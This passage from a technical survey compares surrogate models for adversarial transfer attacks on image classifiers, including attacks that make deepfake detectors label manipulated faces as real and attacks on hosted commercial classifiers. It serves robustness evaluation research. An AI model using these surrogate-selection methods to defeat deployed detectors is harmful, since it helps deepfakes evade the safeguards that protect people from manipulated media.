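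The same pattern appears in the averages for the whole ImageNet matrix. Attacks transferred between BiT and ResNet models 29% of the time on average, and from transformers to those same convolutional models 35% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 13% and 33%, excluding a hybrid model that combines attention with a ResNet. So convolutional surrogates from outside the target's own group did worse on average than transformers, although ResNets were the best surrogates for BiT-50x1 on ImageNet. Transfer within a group wasn't always high either. Attacks between the two BiT models on ImageNet transferred only 25% or 28% of the time, depending on the direction.

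Within the ResNet group, matching the number of layers made little difference. Mahmood and colleagues trained a second copy of each CIFAR model as its surrogate. Attacks built on the copy of ResNet-56 fooled the original on 85.9% of CIFAR-10 images, and attacks built on the much deeper ResNet-164 fooled it on 83.6%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the deeper surrogate did slightly better, at 74.5% against 70.8% for the copy.

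*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) later covered a wider range of designs, with 55 ImageNet models. It measured transfer with VMI-FGSM, an iterative attack that also uses gradients from nearby images. Attacks generally transferred less well between convolutional networks and transformers than between models of similar design. The best surrogates overall were ConvNeXt models, newer convolutional networks that borrow features from transformers, such as splitting the image into patches and using larger filters.

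Liu and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt's gradients contain information typical of both families, but they didn't test this explanation. Size and accuracy probably can't explain the whole advantage, because the base versions of ConvNeXt and Swin, a transformer, each have about 84 million parameters, and with ordinary training their accuracies on clean images are 83.8% and 83.4%. In the formula above, ConvNeXt has a large s, which makes it useful against targets from either family.

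In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of how changing a surrogate's family affects transfer to a convolutional target. They attacked 18 targets through seven surrogates, using 5,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table compares a ResNet-50 surrogate with a ViT-B/16 surrogate on the same three convolutional targets. The diverse-inputs attack randomly resizes and pads the image while computing gradients. Both attacks fooled both surrogates on every image, so the transfer rates are shares of all the images.

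| Target | PGD, ResNet-50 surrogate | PGD, ViT surrogate | Diverse inputs, ResNet-50 surrogate | Diverse inputs, ViT surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.9% | 17.0% | 76.3% | 38.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 49.0% | 11.4% | 85.4% | 38.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 12.2% | 7.8% | 43.5% | 31.8% |

The convolutional surrogate was better every time, by 4 to 47 points. Its advantage was largest for DenseNet-121, which, like ResNet-50, has skip connections that carry a layer's input past the layer to later ones. Inception-v3 has no skip connections and splits its filters into smaller ones, and Yu and colleagues think this design makes it harder to fool with attacks built on other models. Under PGD, ResNet-50 was only slightly better than the transformer as a surrogate for Inception-v3.

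Changing the attack could matter as much as changing the surrogate's family. Images made on the transformer with the diverse-inputs attack fooled VGG-16 nearly as often as images made on ResNet-50 with PGD. Transfer could also be weaker within a family than between families. PGD images made on ViT-B/16 fooled Swin-B, another transformer, 14.0% of the time, less often than they fooled the convolutional VGG-16.

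### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede and colleagues designed their set of models so that architecture, pretraining and training data varied independently. A deepfake detector is an image classifier with two classes, real and manipulated. Each of the 60 detectors combines one option from each row:

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Backbone (the network that processes the image) | Convolutional: ResNet-34, Xception, EfficientNet-B4. Transformer: DeiT-S, ViT-B/16, Swin-T |
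| Pretraining | ImageNet, or face recognition |
| Manipulated images used for training | Face swaps, facial reenactment, fully synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four |

The researchers perturbed 2,000 manipulated images separately on each detector, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so that the detector would label them real. They then tested every perturbed image on every detector, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors for each of two attacks. The transfer rate is the share of manipulated images that the target classified correctly before the attack but labelled real afterwards.

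One attack was AutoAttack, adapted to two classes. The other, CW–EOT, averages its objective over ten randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image at each step. It is also designed to push the surrogate's score past the decision threshold by a set margin. Both attacks succeeded on the surrogate itself more than 99% of the time on average.

To isolate the effect of the backbone, Mamede and colleagues fixed the pretraining and training data of both surrogate and target, then compared pairs that shared a backbone with pairs that didn't. They averaged the differences over every available combination of pretraining and data. Ten of the 100 combinations were unavailable because the surrogate and target had identical pretraining and data, so a pair with the same backbone would be one detector attacking itself. The backbone effect therefore comes from the other 90, in which the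 pretraining or the data always differs. The researchers estimated the effects of the other factors the same way.

| What surrogate and target share | Increase under AutoAttack (points) | Increase under CW–EOT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Architecture family, with different backbones | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
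| Training data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Each detector appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. To allow for this, the researchers recalculated each effect 60 times, leaving out one detector each time. For training data they did this 48 times, because that comparison excludes detectors trained on all four types.

The backbone row compares a shared backbone with all other backbones from both families. In each combination, 12 of the 30 pairs with different backbones are within a family and 18 are across families. These counts allow a rough estimate of the loss at each step away from an exact match. AutoAttack loses about 20 points when the backbone changes within the same family, and about 4 more when the family changes too. For CW–EOT, the two losses are about 9 and 7 points.

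A loss of four to seven points is modest compared with the loss from using a surrogate whose pretraining differs from the target's. Under CW–EOT, sharing the target's pretraining had three times the effect of sharing its architecture family. Under AutoAttack, the simple average transfer rate was 12% when the pretraining matched and 2% or 3% when it didn't.

General differences in surrogate strength can't explain the family effect, because each backbone makes up the same share of the within-family and cross-family pairs, both as surrogate and as target. In the formula, s and v cancel out, leaving the difference in c. The result depends on only three backbones per family, although removing any one backbone or training set didn't change the ranking of the main effects.

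### Why the leading factor changed with the attack

The shared backbone had the largest effect under AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data had the largest effects under CW–EOT. Direct comparisons between the attacks confirmed that all three effects differed. The increase in the family effect, from 3.7 to 7.1 points, could be due to chance.

Mamede and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack and CW–EOT exploit different similarities between models. AutoAttack may depend more on similar responses to very small changes around an image, which detectors with the same backbone may share even after different training. CW–EOT may depend more on shared visual cues, which detectors with the same training history may rely on even if their architectures differ.

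The design of CW–EOT fits this account. A pattern that fools the surrogate only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid will stop working when the attack rotates or shifts the image. Averaging over transformed copies therefore favours perturbations that disturb broader cues, and a model with another architecture may have learned those cues from the same data. But the study didn't measure gradients or internal representations, so this explanation is untested. The two attacks also differ in their loss functions and in whether they aim for a margin, and either difference could have contributed.

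How much architecture matters therefore depends on the attack. Results from AutoAttack alone would lead analysts to identify the target's backbone, while results from CW–EOT alone would lead them to find out how the target was trained.

### What the oracle evaluations reveal

The average transfer rate over all pairs was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW–EOT. The corresponding transfer accuracies suggest that a typical detector still recognises 93% and 80%, respectively, of the manipulated images it recognised before manipulation. To see how much these averages hide, Mamede and colleagues ran "oracle evaluations", which count an image as a success if the attack on at least one eligible surrogate fools the target.

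The self-excluding oracle uses all 59 other detectors as surrogates. The strict oracle excludes every surrogate that shares the target's exact backbone or whose training data includes all the manipulated images the target was trained on. This leaves 30 surrogates for a target trained on one type of manipulation and 40 for a target trained on all four.

| Surrogates used | AutoAttack | CW–EOT | Either attack |
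|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, averaged | 7.2% | 19.5% | not applicable |
| Strict oracle | 29.7% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Self-excluding oracle | 91.9% | 90.0% | 96.4% |

The strict oracle lowers the average estimate of accuracy under attack to about 36%, and the self-excluding oracle lowers it to under 4%. These figures can be much lower than the single-surrogate averages because different surrogates succeed on different images. If 30 surrogates all fooled the target on the same 7% of images, the oracle would also fool it on only 7%. If each surrogate fooled it on a different 7%, 15 of them would cover every image.

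AutoAttack depended more on closely related surrogates than CW–EOT did. Excluding these surrogates cut AutoAttack's oracle rate by 62 points and CW–EOT's by 27. With CW–EOT, an analyst who couldn't match the target's backbone or training data would still have found most of the failures.

An attacker who can submit only one version of each image should expect lower success rates than these, because the oracle checks afterwards which version worked. The oracle result is still a valid upper bound on worst-case robust accuracy, since an analyst can submit every version. Mamede and colleagues didn't include a random-noise control. Even the strict oracle has 60 to 80 perturbed versions per image, so some successes may come from images so close to a detector's threshold that many different perturbations would push them over it.

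The strict oracle allows surrogates from the target's own family, so it doesn't test cross-family surrogates alone. For a ResNet-34 target, it includes Xception and EfficientNet-B4, which are also convolutional, and half of its surrogates have the target's pretraining. The researchers released their perturbed images and full results, so others could calculate an oracle that uses only the opposite family. That would better guide an analyst who has a convolutional target and only transformer surrogates.

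### Stronger attacks and harder targets

The gap between convolutional and transformer targets can almost disappear under a strong enough attack. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks. They tested many of them with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table averages results over three convolutional targets (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four that they class as vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

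| Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 29.3% | 12.3% | 17 |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% | 27 |
| Diverse inputs | 64.8% | 40.5% | 24 |
| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% | 12 |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 4 |

MEF looks for perturbations that still work when the image changes slightly, and OPS is the transformation-based attack from the perturbation sweeps. As the attacks get stronger, the gap widens and then narrows, much as it does when the perturbation budget grows. In the first-order theory, a better transfer attack acts like a larger effective budget. As in those sweeps, some of OPS's successes at 16/255 may come from damage to the images.

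These results come from a single convolutional surrogate, one row of a matrix, so they can't show whether a transformer surrogate would have been worse for VGG-16 or better for Swin. The transformers may simply have been harder to fool, which would be a difference in v, not c.

In the medical-imaging study by Curl and colleagues, transfer rates depended almost entirely on the target. Among four convolutional networks, attacks fooled Inception-v3 81.2% to 82.4% of the time and ResNet-50 72.0% to 73.5% of the time, whichever of the other three was the surrogate. Changing the surrogate therefore moved the estimate by less than two points, while changing the target could move it by about ten. Among three transformers, all the rates were between 91.1% and 93.4%.

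The researchers tested pairs only within a family, so the study can't show how a surrogate from another family would perform. The small differences between surrogates are also weak evidence that they are interchangeable. Many of the predictions were probably wrong before any attack, and those errors would be the same whichever surrogate was used. They would also explain why six of the seven attacks had average transfer rates within a point of each other, although some of those attacks are usually much stronger than others.

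### Asymmetry between the families

Early studies found that attacks transferred better from transformers to convolutional networks than in the other direction. In the ImageNet matrix of Mahmood and colleagues, transfer rates averaged 35% from transformers to convolutional networks and 17% in reverse. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 42.5% from ViT-L-16 to BiT-50x1 and 5.7% in reverse. These directions follow the matrix's caption and the examples in the text, but another sentence in the paper swaps the axes. Yu and colleagues found the same asymmetry with PGD, with rates of 10.2% from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 and 2.3% in reverse.

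Taken at face value, this is good news for an analyst who has a convolutional target and only transformer surrogates. But reversing a pair changes both the surrogate and the target. If the match c is the same in both directions, the difference between the two rates is

$$t_{ij} - t_{ji} = (s_i - s_j) + (v_j - v_i)$$

so it depends only on the general strength and vulnerability of the two models. The first-order theory also gives no reason for the match to depend on direction under an ℓ2 budget, because the cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate. A transformer that is harder to fool in general would produce the observed asymmetry without being a better surrogate. The PGD results for VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 fit this reading, since the transformer was the weaker surrogate for all three.

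The deepfake study found no consistent asymmetry. Under AutoAttack, transfer from transformers to convolutional networks was 2.3 points lower than in the opposite direction, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Under CW–EOT, it was 0.9 points higher, with a confidence interval of −7.3 to 9.1 points, which is wide enough to include a moderate asymmetry in either direction. The study's convolutional backbones and transformers all had the same choice of pretraining and training data, unlike the models in the older ImageNet comparisons. The earlier asymmetry may therefore have come from differences in training, though the task, budget and attacks also changed.

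The choice of attack can also make transformers look like poor surrogates. A vision transformer passes an image through a series of blocks, and standard attacks use only the prediction after the last one. In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) argue that such attacks don't make full use of the transformer's structure. The researchers applied the model's final classifier to the output of every block and attacked all the resulting predictions together.

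This made attacks on the same transformers transfer much better. Training small modules to help the classifier use the output of the earlier blocks improved transfer further, since the first six blocks were almost useless on their own. If a new attack makes the same model a better surrogate, the earlier low transfer rates can't be a fixed property of its architecture.

### What the matrices can say about causes

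A difference between blocks of a matrix of pairwise results can be attributed to architecture only if the families are otherwise alike, and in most of these studies they aren't. Mahmood and colleagues used transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K and conventional ResNets that were not. On CIFAR-10, this pretraining seems to have mattered more than the family. The BiT-50x1 target is convolutional but has the same pretraining as the transformers. Adversarial examples made on three transformers fooled it on 43% to 61% of images, compared with about 22% for examples made on the two ResNets.

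On ImageNet the order reversed. Adversarial examples from the ResNets fooled BiT-50x1 about 55% of the time, compared with 34% to 41% for those from the transformers. Shared pretraining therefore can't explain every result. The ImageNet ResNets were trained on photographs for the same task as the target, which may have made up for the missing pretraining.

Size is another possible confounder. When Naseer and colleagues used a standard momentum attack, the 86-million-parameter version of the DeiT transformer was a worse surrogate than the 5-million-parameter version for both a ResNet and a larger transformer. In a study that compares a small convolutional network with a large transformer, this effect could look like an effect of architecture. Accuracy is also a possible confounder. In the table of surrogates for ResNet-50, the best surrogate had the lowest clean accuracy, but a comparison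 of six surrogates of different kinds cannot show whether accuracy itself played a role.

The deepfake experiment removes much of this confounding because each backbone appears with every combination of pretraining and data. The family effect may still include training choices that go with the family. For face recognition, for example, the researchers trained all the convolutional networks with one optimiser and all the transformers with another. They also trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much transfer varies with the random starting weights. They used two-class detectors with ordinary training, so the effect sizes may differ for classifiers with a thousand classes or for adversarially trained models.

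None of these matrices includes logistic regression or an ordinary fully connected network, so the loss of four to seven points with a transformer surrogate does not indicate how large the loss would be with a linear one.

Two families can share weaknesses even when the transfer rate between them is low. Mahmood and colleagues demonstrated this with an ImageNet transformer and BiT-152x4. Adversarial images made on the transformer alone fooled the BiT model only 26.3% of the time. They then combined the gradients of both models, weighting the transformer's gradient by its attention to each part of the image. This attack succeeded 91.8% of the time against a system that picked one of the two models at random for each image. For the two models' average error rate to be that high, at least 83% of the images must have fooled both. Most images therefore had perturbations that worked on both models,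 but attacks on the transformer alone seldom produced them.

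## Whether training matters more than architecture when models are defended

When a convolutional target is defended by adversarial training, the surrogate's training affects the estimate more than its architecture family does. In experiments by Awad and colleagues, attacks crafted on an adversarially trained transformer reduced the accuracy of such targets to 24% on average, while attacks crafted on convolutional networks with ordinary training reduced it to 47%. An analyst who can match either the target's training or its architecture family, but not both, should therefore match the training. For an undefended target, matching the architecture family can matter more.

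### How adversarial training changes gradients

Ordinary training minimises the loss on images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights and ε is the training budget, which can differ from the budget an analyst later tests. The developer usually approximates the inner maximum with a few steps of PGD against the current weights, updates the weights on the resulting images, and repeats this for each batch.

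A linear classifier shows why adversarial training changes the gradient's direction. In an invented example, one pixel is +0.5 in the first class and −0.5 in the second, and 300 faint pixels are +0.05 and −0.05. Suppose ordinary training weights each pixel in proportion to these values. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1 during adversarial training, they can reverse every faint pixel, so the training gives those pixels zero weight and relies on the strong one. Both classifiers have the same architecture and label every clean image correctly, but their gradient alignment is 0.5.

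Deep networks seem to change in a similar way. Awad and colleagues compared two versions of DenseNet-121 using integrated gradients, which estimates each pixel's contribution to a prediction. In an illustration from a few images, the adversarially trained version relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. Djilani and colleagues measured the cosine between surrogate and target loss gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images. Defended targets aligned better with defended surrogates than with ordinary ones, even when the defended surrogates had very different architectures and sizes.

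### One architecture with and without the defence

Djilani and colleagues tested how much a defence reduces transfer by attacking two ResNet-50 targets, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training from 2020. The surrogate was always an ordinary WideResNet-50-2, so only the target's training changed. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and counted how often an attack changed the target's prediction. One of their strongest attacks, LGV, trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, saves copies of its weights during that training, and attacks those copies.

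| Attack | Target's training | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | Ordinary | 57.8% | 77.3% | 88.8% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | Adversarial | 1.5% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| LGV | Ordinary | 90.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| LGV | Adversarial | 1.3% | 5.3% | 15.2% |

The study's best-known figure is a fall in LGV's success rate from 87.39% to 2.17%. That comparison uses an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained ResNet-18, so the architecture changes as well as the training. The table shows that the fall is just as steep when both targets are ResNet-50s. (The paper also gives 2.92% instead of 1.3% for LGV against the defended ResNet-50 at 4/255, which makes little difference.)

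The defended network is much less robust than these rates suggest. AutoAttack succeeded 43.8% of the time when run directly on it at 4/255. Running LGV for five times as many steps at 16/255 didn't close the gap, since its success rate rose only from 15.2% to 16.4%.

### Replacing an ordinary surrogate with a defended one

In the next experiment, Djilani and colleagues changed only the surrogate's training. They made attacks on an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 and on an adversarially trained one, both convolutional. They took the defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table gives success rates at 4/255 for transfer attacks made with momentum iterative FGSM.

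| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Defended surrogate | Direct AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 51.6% | 16.0% | not given |
| ResNet-18, defended | 1.0% | 12.4% | 50.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L, defended | 0.6% | 9.7% | 26.0% |
| Swin-L, defended | 0.5% | 8.9% | 26.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L combined with Swin-L | 2.0% | 7.6% | 25.5% |

Against the three fully defended models, attacks made with the defended surrogate succeeded 12 to 18 times as often as those made with the ordinary one. They were nearly as effective against Swin-L, a transformer, as against ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, and direct attacks on these two targets succeed equally often. With matching training, the mismatch in architecture family lowered the success rate by less than a percentage point in this comparison.

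The gain was still small in absolute terms, averaging about 6.5 points over eleven attacks and the four targets with some defence. The best result against Swin-L was 12.55%, less than half the rate of a direct attack. It came from an attack that adjusts the weights of several surrogates according to the target's responses.

The choice of surrogate also changed the ranking of targets. The last model in the table combines a defended network with an ordinary one. Attacks made with the ordinary surrogate succeeded twice as often against this combined model as against ResNet-18, although direct attacks succeed twice as often against ResNet-18 as against the combined model. The defended surrogate gave the correct ranking. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary component makes the combined model vulnerable to ordinary surrogates.

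LGV provides a further check because its extra training can remove a surrogate's robustness without changing its architecture. The copies that LGV made from the defended WideResNet-101-2 had 0% accuracy under direct attack. Copies made by another method, which randomly perturbs the network's skip connections without retraining it, averaged 51.5%. LGV's copies then behaved like ordinary surrogates, fooling the undefended ResNet-50 81.3% of the time and the four other targets between 1.6% and 4.9% of the time.

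Djilani and colleagues also conclude that, within a type of defence, a target's architecture has limited impact on how well it resists attacks. AutoAttack succeeded 28.0% of the time against a defended ConvNeXt-B and 27.1% against a Swin-B with the same kind of defence. The comparison varied the targets and kept the surrogates fixed, so it isn't evidence about whether a surrogate should share the target's family. Transfer rates for these two models were also mostly near 1%, so any effect of architecture would be hard to detect.

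### Training and family compared directly

Awad and colleagues varied both architecture and training. They took 36 architectures and adversarially trained a version of each with a perturbation budget of 2/255. To save computation, they used a method that replays each batch four times and uses each gradient calculation to update both the weights and the perturbations.

The transfer test used four small surrogates (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and the transformer ViT-Tiny) and eight larger targets, seven of them convolutional. Each model had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack, momentum integrated gradients, averages gradients over 20 versions of the image that range from almost black to full brightness, then adds momentum. The test used 2,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

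Averaging their results over the seven convolutional targets gives the following accuracies, which count images the target already misclassified as errors.

| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.5% | 63.8% |
| Convolutional, ordinary | 27.3% | 46.7% |
| Transformer, ordinary | 41.1% | 49.4% |
| Convolutional, adversarially trained | 22.2% | 9.0% |
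| Transformer, adversarially trained | 34.3% | 23.8% |

For the defended targets, switching a convolutional surrogate from ordinary to adversarial training lowered the estimate by 38 points. Switching from a transformer to a convolutional surrogate lowered it by only 3 points when both had ordinary training. The adversarially trained transformer gave a lower estimate than every ordinary convolutional surrogate for all seven defended targets. For undefended targets, the ordinary convolutional surrogates gave estimates 7 points lower than the adversarially trained transformer did.

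Family still mattered once the training matched, since the convolutional surrogates then had an advantage of 15 points. ViT-Tiny wasn't simply a weak surrogate, because the result reversed when the target was ViT-Base. Attacks from the adversarially trained ViT-Tiny left the defended ViT-Base with 6.9% accuracy, compared with 19.3% for the three convolutional surrogates. (The paper's text gives 11.95% for the transformer pair, but its full results give 6.9%.)

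The advantage could come from the nearly identical designs of ViT-Tiny and ViT-Base rather than their shared family, since there was only one transformer surrogate and one transformer target. The convolutional networks and transformers also had different optimisers and training schedules. Among Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained models, convolutional surrogates had no consistent advantage for convolutional targets.

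Awad and colleagues tested smaller budgets only with direct attacks. Their adversarially trained DenseNet-201 had about 65% accuracy on clean images. Direct PGD reduced this to 50% at 1/255, 35% at 2/255, 15% at 4/255 and 10% at 5/255. Attacks from ordinary convolutional surrogates at 16/255 reduced the same model's accuracy only to 44% to 47%, less damage than the direct attack did at 2/255, an eighth of the budget. Attacks from adversarially trained convolutional surrogates reduced it to 7% to 9%, slightly below the direct result at 5/255. This comparison is approximate because the direct tests used more images and a different attack.

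### When the analyst doesn't know whether the target is defended

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* treats this uncertainty as a game. The attacker chooses between a defended and an undefended surrogate, and the owner chooses whether to deploy a defended target. The researchers estimated the outcomes by running nine attacks on 181 models. The table gives the targets' average error rates on ImageNet at 4/255 under VNI-FGSM, a momentum attack that also uses gradients from nearby images.

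| Surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Without an attack, the error rates were 24.22% for undefended targets and 28.34% for defended ones. An attacker who knows that the target is defended picks a defended surrogate and gets 36.41%. An attacker who doesn't know can choose an undefended surrogate with a probability q that makes the owner's decision irrelevant:

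$$58.16\,q + 34.84\,(1-q) = 30.01\,q + 36.41\,(1-q)$$

The solution is q ≈ 0.053, which gives an error rate of 36.07% whichever target the owner deploys. Knowing about the defence therefore gains the attacker 0.34 points. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, the gain ranged from 0 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the attack, the gain was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

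These values are small because an attacker facing a strategic owner should use a defended surrogate most of the time. Always using an undefended one weakens the attack much more. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the best attack from undefended surrogates raised the error rate of defended targets by 4.61 points, compared with 17.19 points for the best attack from defended surrogates.

The game also limits the attacker to one surrogate. An analyst can put both in a surrogate panel, so not knowing about the defence means more computation but not necessarily a looser estimate.

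Whether the surrogate had any defence mattered more than how robust it was. The error rate of defended CIFAR-10 targets, averaged over the nine attacks, was 14.8% with undefended surrogates, 19.4% with the least robust defended surrogate, 21.3% with the median one and 20.6% with the most robust one.

The finding that robustness didn't predict transfer comes from a follow-up test in which the researchers divided 68 ranked CIFAR-10 models into tenths and drew one surrogate at random from each. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its success against the other defended models ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten surrogates, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.9. The test shows that a high rank doesn't guarantee a good surrogate, but it can't rule out a moderate relationship between robustness and transfer.

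### Do robust models make better surrogates in general?

Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained models make better surrogates for both defended and undefended targets, while the other two studies find this only for defended targets. The last two columns show how the target's errors change when a defended surrogate replaces an ordinary one.

| Study | Test budget | Attacks | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
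|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 1 | 6 points more | 35 points more |
| Djilani and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | 11 | 35 points fewer | 6 points more |
| Transparency study, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 9 | at least 49 points fewer | 5 to 6 points more |
| Transparency study, ImageNet | 4/255 | 9 | at least 25 points fewer | 2 to 3 points more |

All three studies found an effect in the same direction for defended targets, but their results conflict for undefended ones. The size of the effect on defended targets varies, probably in part because Awad and colleagues attacked at eight times the budget they had trained their models for.

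The strength of the surrogate's adversarial training could explain much of how well its attacks transfer. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained surrogates adversarially with a range of ℓ2 budgets. Small budgets made attacks transfer better than ordinary training did, but transfer declined as the budget grew further.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. Adversarial training reduces the curvature of the surrogate's loss, so its gradient changes less as an attack moves the image, and the perturbation depends less on features specific to the surrogate. But it also makes the surrogate's gradients less aligned with those of ordinary models, they think because adversarial images differ from the natural images on which those models trained. The lower curvature matters more when the perturbations used in training are small, and the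 loss of alignment matters more when they are large. The smoothest adversarially trained models therefore weren't the best surrogates, which qualifies the advice of Demontis and colleagues to use strongly regularised ones.

The surrogates of Awad and colleagues were only mildly robust, as all four had less than 14% accuracy under direct PGD at 4/255. The defended surrogate in Djilani and colleagues' test was much stronger, judging by the 51.5% average for its lightly perturbed copies. Zhang and colleagues would predict an improvement with mildly robust surrogates and a loss with stronger ones, although the exact turning point for models trained with ℓ∞ can't be determined from their ℓ2 training budgets.

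The test budget could also contribute. Some of the failures at 16/255 may come from damage to the images, and Awad and colleagues included no random-noise control to check this. Wang and colleagues also found that one robust surrogate was very effective against ordinary classifiers at 16/255, but another was ineffective at 4/255.

Even at 16/255, the ordinary surrogate did better than the adversarially trained one in five of the 32 pairs with an undefended target. Three of those five paired a small model with a larger one of the same design. For example, DenseNet-201 kept 8.5% accuracy under attacks from an ordinary DenseNet-121 and 12.0% under attacks from the adversarially trained version.

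No experiment here varies training strength, test budget and attack independently, so how much each contributes is unknown. The studies conflict on whether a mildly robust surrogate beats an ordinary one for undefended targets at small budgets, but not on which surrogate to use when the target is known to be defended.

### What a low transfer rate means

If a strong attack using an ordinary convolutional surrogate rarely fools a target whose training is unknown, this suggests that the target has a defence. LGV, for example, changed about 90% of an ordinary ResNet-50's predictions and almost none of a defended one's. A weak attack's failure may not suggest a defence, since plain PGD at 4/255 seldom transferred even between the undefended models of Wang and colleagues. Running the same attack on a model known to be undefended shows whether it could have succeeded.

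A low transfer success rate is very little evidence of how robust a defended target is. The momentum attack with the ordinary surrogate succeeded on 1.0% of images for the defended ResNet-18 and 0.5% for Swin-L, while direct attacks succeeded on about half of images for ResNet-18 and a quarter for Swin-L. An analyst who saw only the transfer results would consider both models almost invulnerable and could easily miss the difference between them.

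A defended surrogate, even one from another family, is therefore a more useful next test than a second ordinary convolutional network. Djilani and colleagues also ran the Square Attack, which needs no surrogate. It tries random square-shaped changes to an image and keeps those that lower the target's score for the correct class. With at most 1,000 queries per image, it succeeded against the defended ResNet-18 20.6% of the time, more than any of their transfer attacks from either surrogate. However, it requires the target's scores as well as its labels, and its success rate was still 30 points below the direct attack's.

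## Tests on hosted commercial classifiers

Commercial image classifiers often misclassify adversarial images made on a surrogate, but no test described here shows whether a convolutional service needs a convolutional surrogate. Companies rarely disclose the architecture, so an analyst usually can't tell which surrogates match it. They may also keep secret the training data and how the service resizes or compresses an image before classifying it. The perturbation budget therefore applies to the uploaded file, not to the pixels that the model receives.

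The analyst also has no white-box result to compare with the estimate. The missing comparison matters less as the transfer rate rises. If a surrogate's images fool a service 96% of the time, transfer accuracy is 4%, so the worst-case accuracy is between 0% and 4%. If they fool it 7% of the time, the worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 93%.

### A neural network of unknown design

MetaMind ran an online service that trained neural networks on customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and 36 hours later they had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy on held-out images. They knew its training data and that it was a neural network, but not whether it was convolutional.

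The researchers trained two surrogates on the service's labels, using the same method as in their local experiments, and attacked both surrogates with FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

| Images that started the surrogate's training | Surrogate's accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test images | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The two surrogates' transfer rates differed by 5.5 points, which shows that a surrogate can be 14 points less accurate and still give a fairly similar estimate. Both surrogates had the same convolutional architecture, so this comparison doesn't test whether the choice of architecture matters.

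The high rates don't show that MetaMind's network was convolutional. In the local experiment, a surrogate with the target's exact architecture had a transfer rate of 75.74% at a budget of 0.4. The MetaMind network failed more often at a smaller budget, which suggests that it was easier to fool in general.

Some of the network's errors may also have come from the size of the perturbation, since a budget of 0.3 can change a pixel value by up to 76 of its 255 steps. As the budget grew, the network labelled more and more images as 4s and 8s, and at 0.25 it labelled 89% of the perturbed 3s as 8s. A classifier that gave one or two fixed answers regardless of the image would be wrong about 90% of the time. Papernot and colleagues reported no random-noise control to separate this effect from transfer.

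### Logistic regression surrogates on Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google also offered to train classifiers on uploaded data. Given the MNIST training set, Amazon's service produced a classifier with 92.17% accuracy and Google's produced one with 92%. Papernot and colleagues attacked each service using two surrogates, a logistic regression model and a deep network, presumably the convolutional one from their laboratory tests. The table gives the share of 10,000 perturbed test images that each service misclassified at a budget of 0.3.

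| Labels used to train the surrogate | Amazon, deep network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, deep network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with the improved procedure | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The improved procedure combines the reversed steps and the limit on queries from the laboratory tests.

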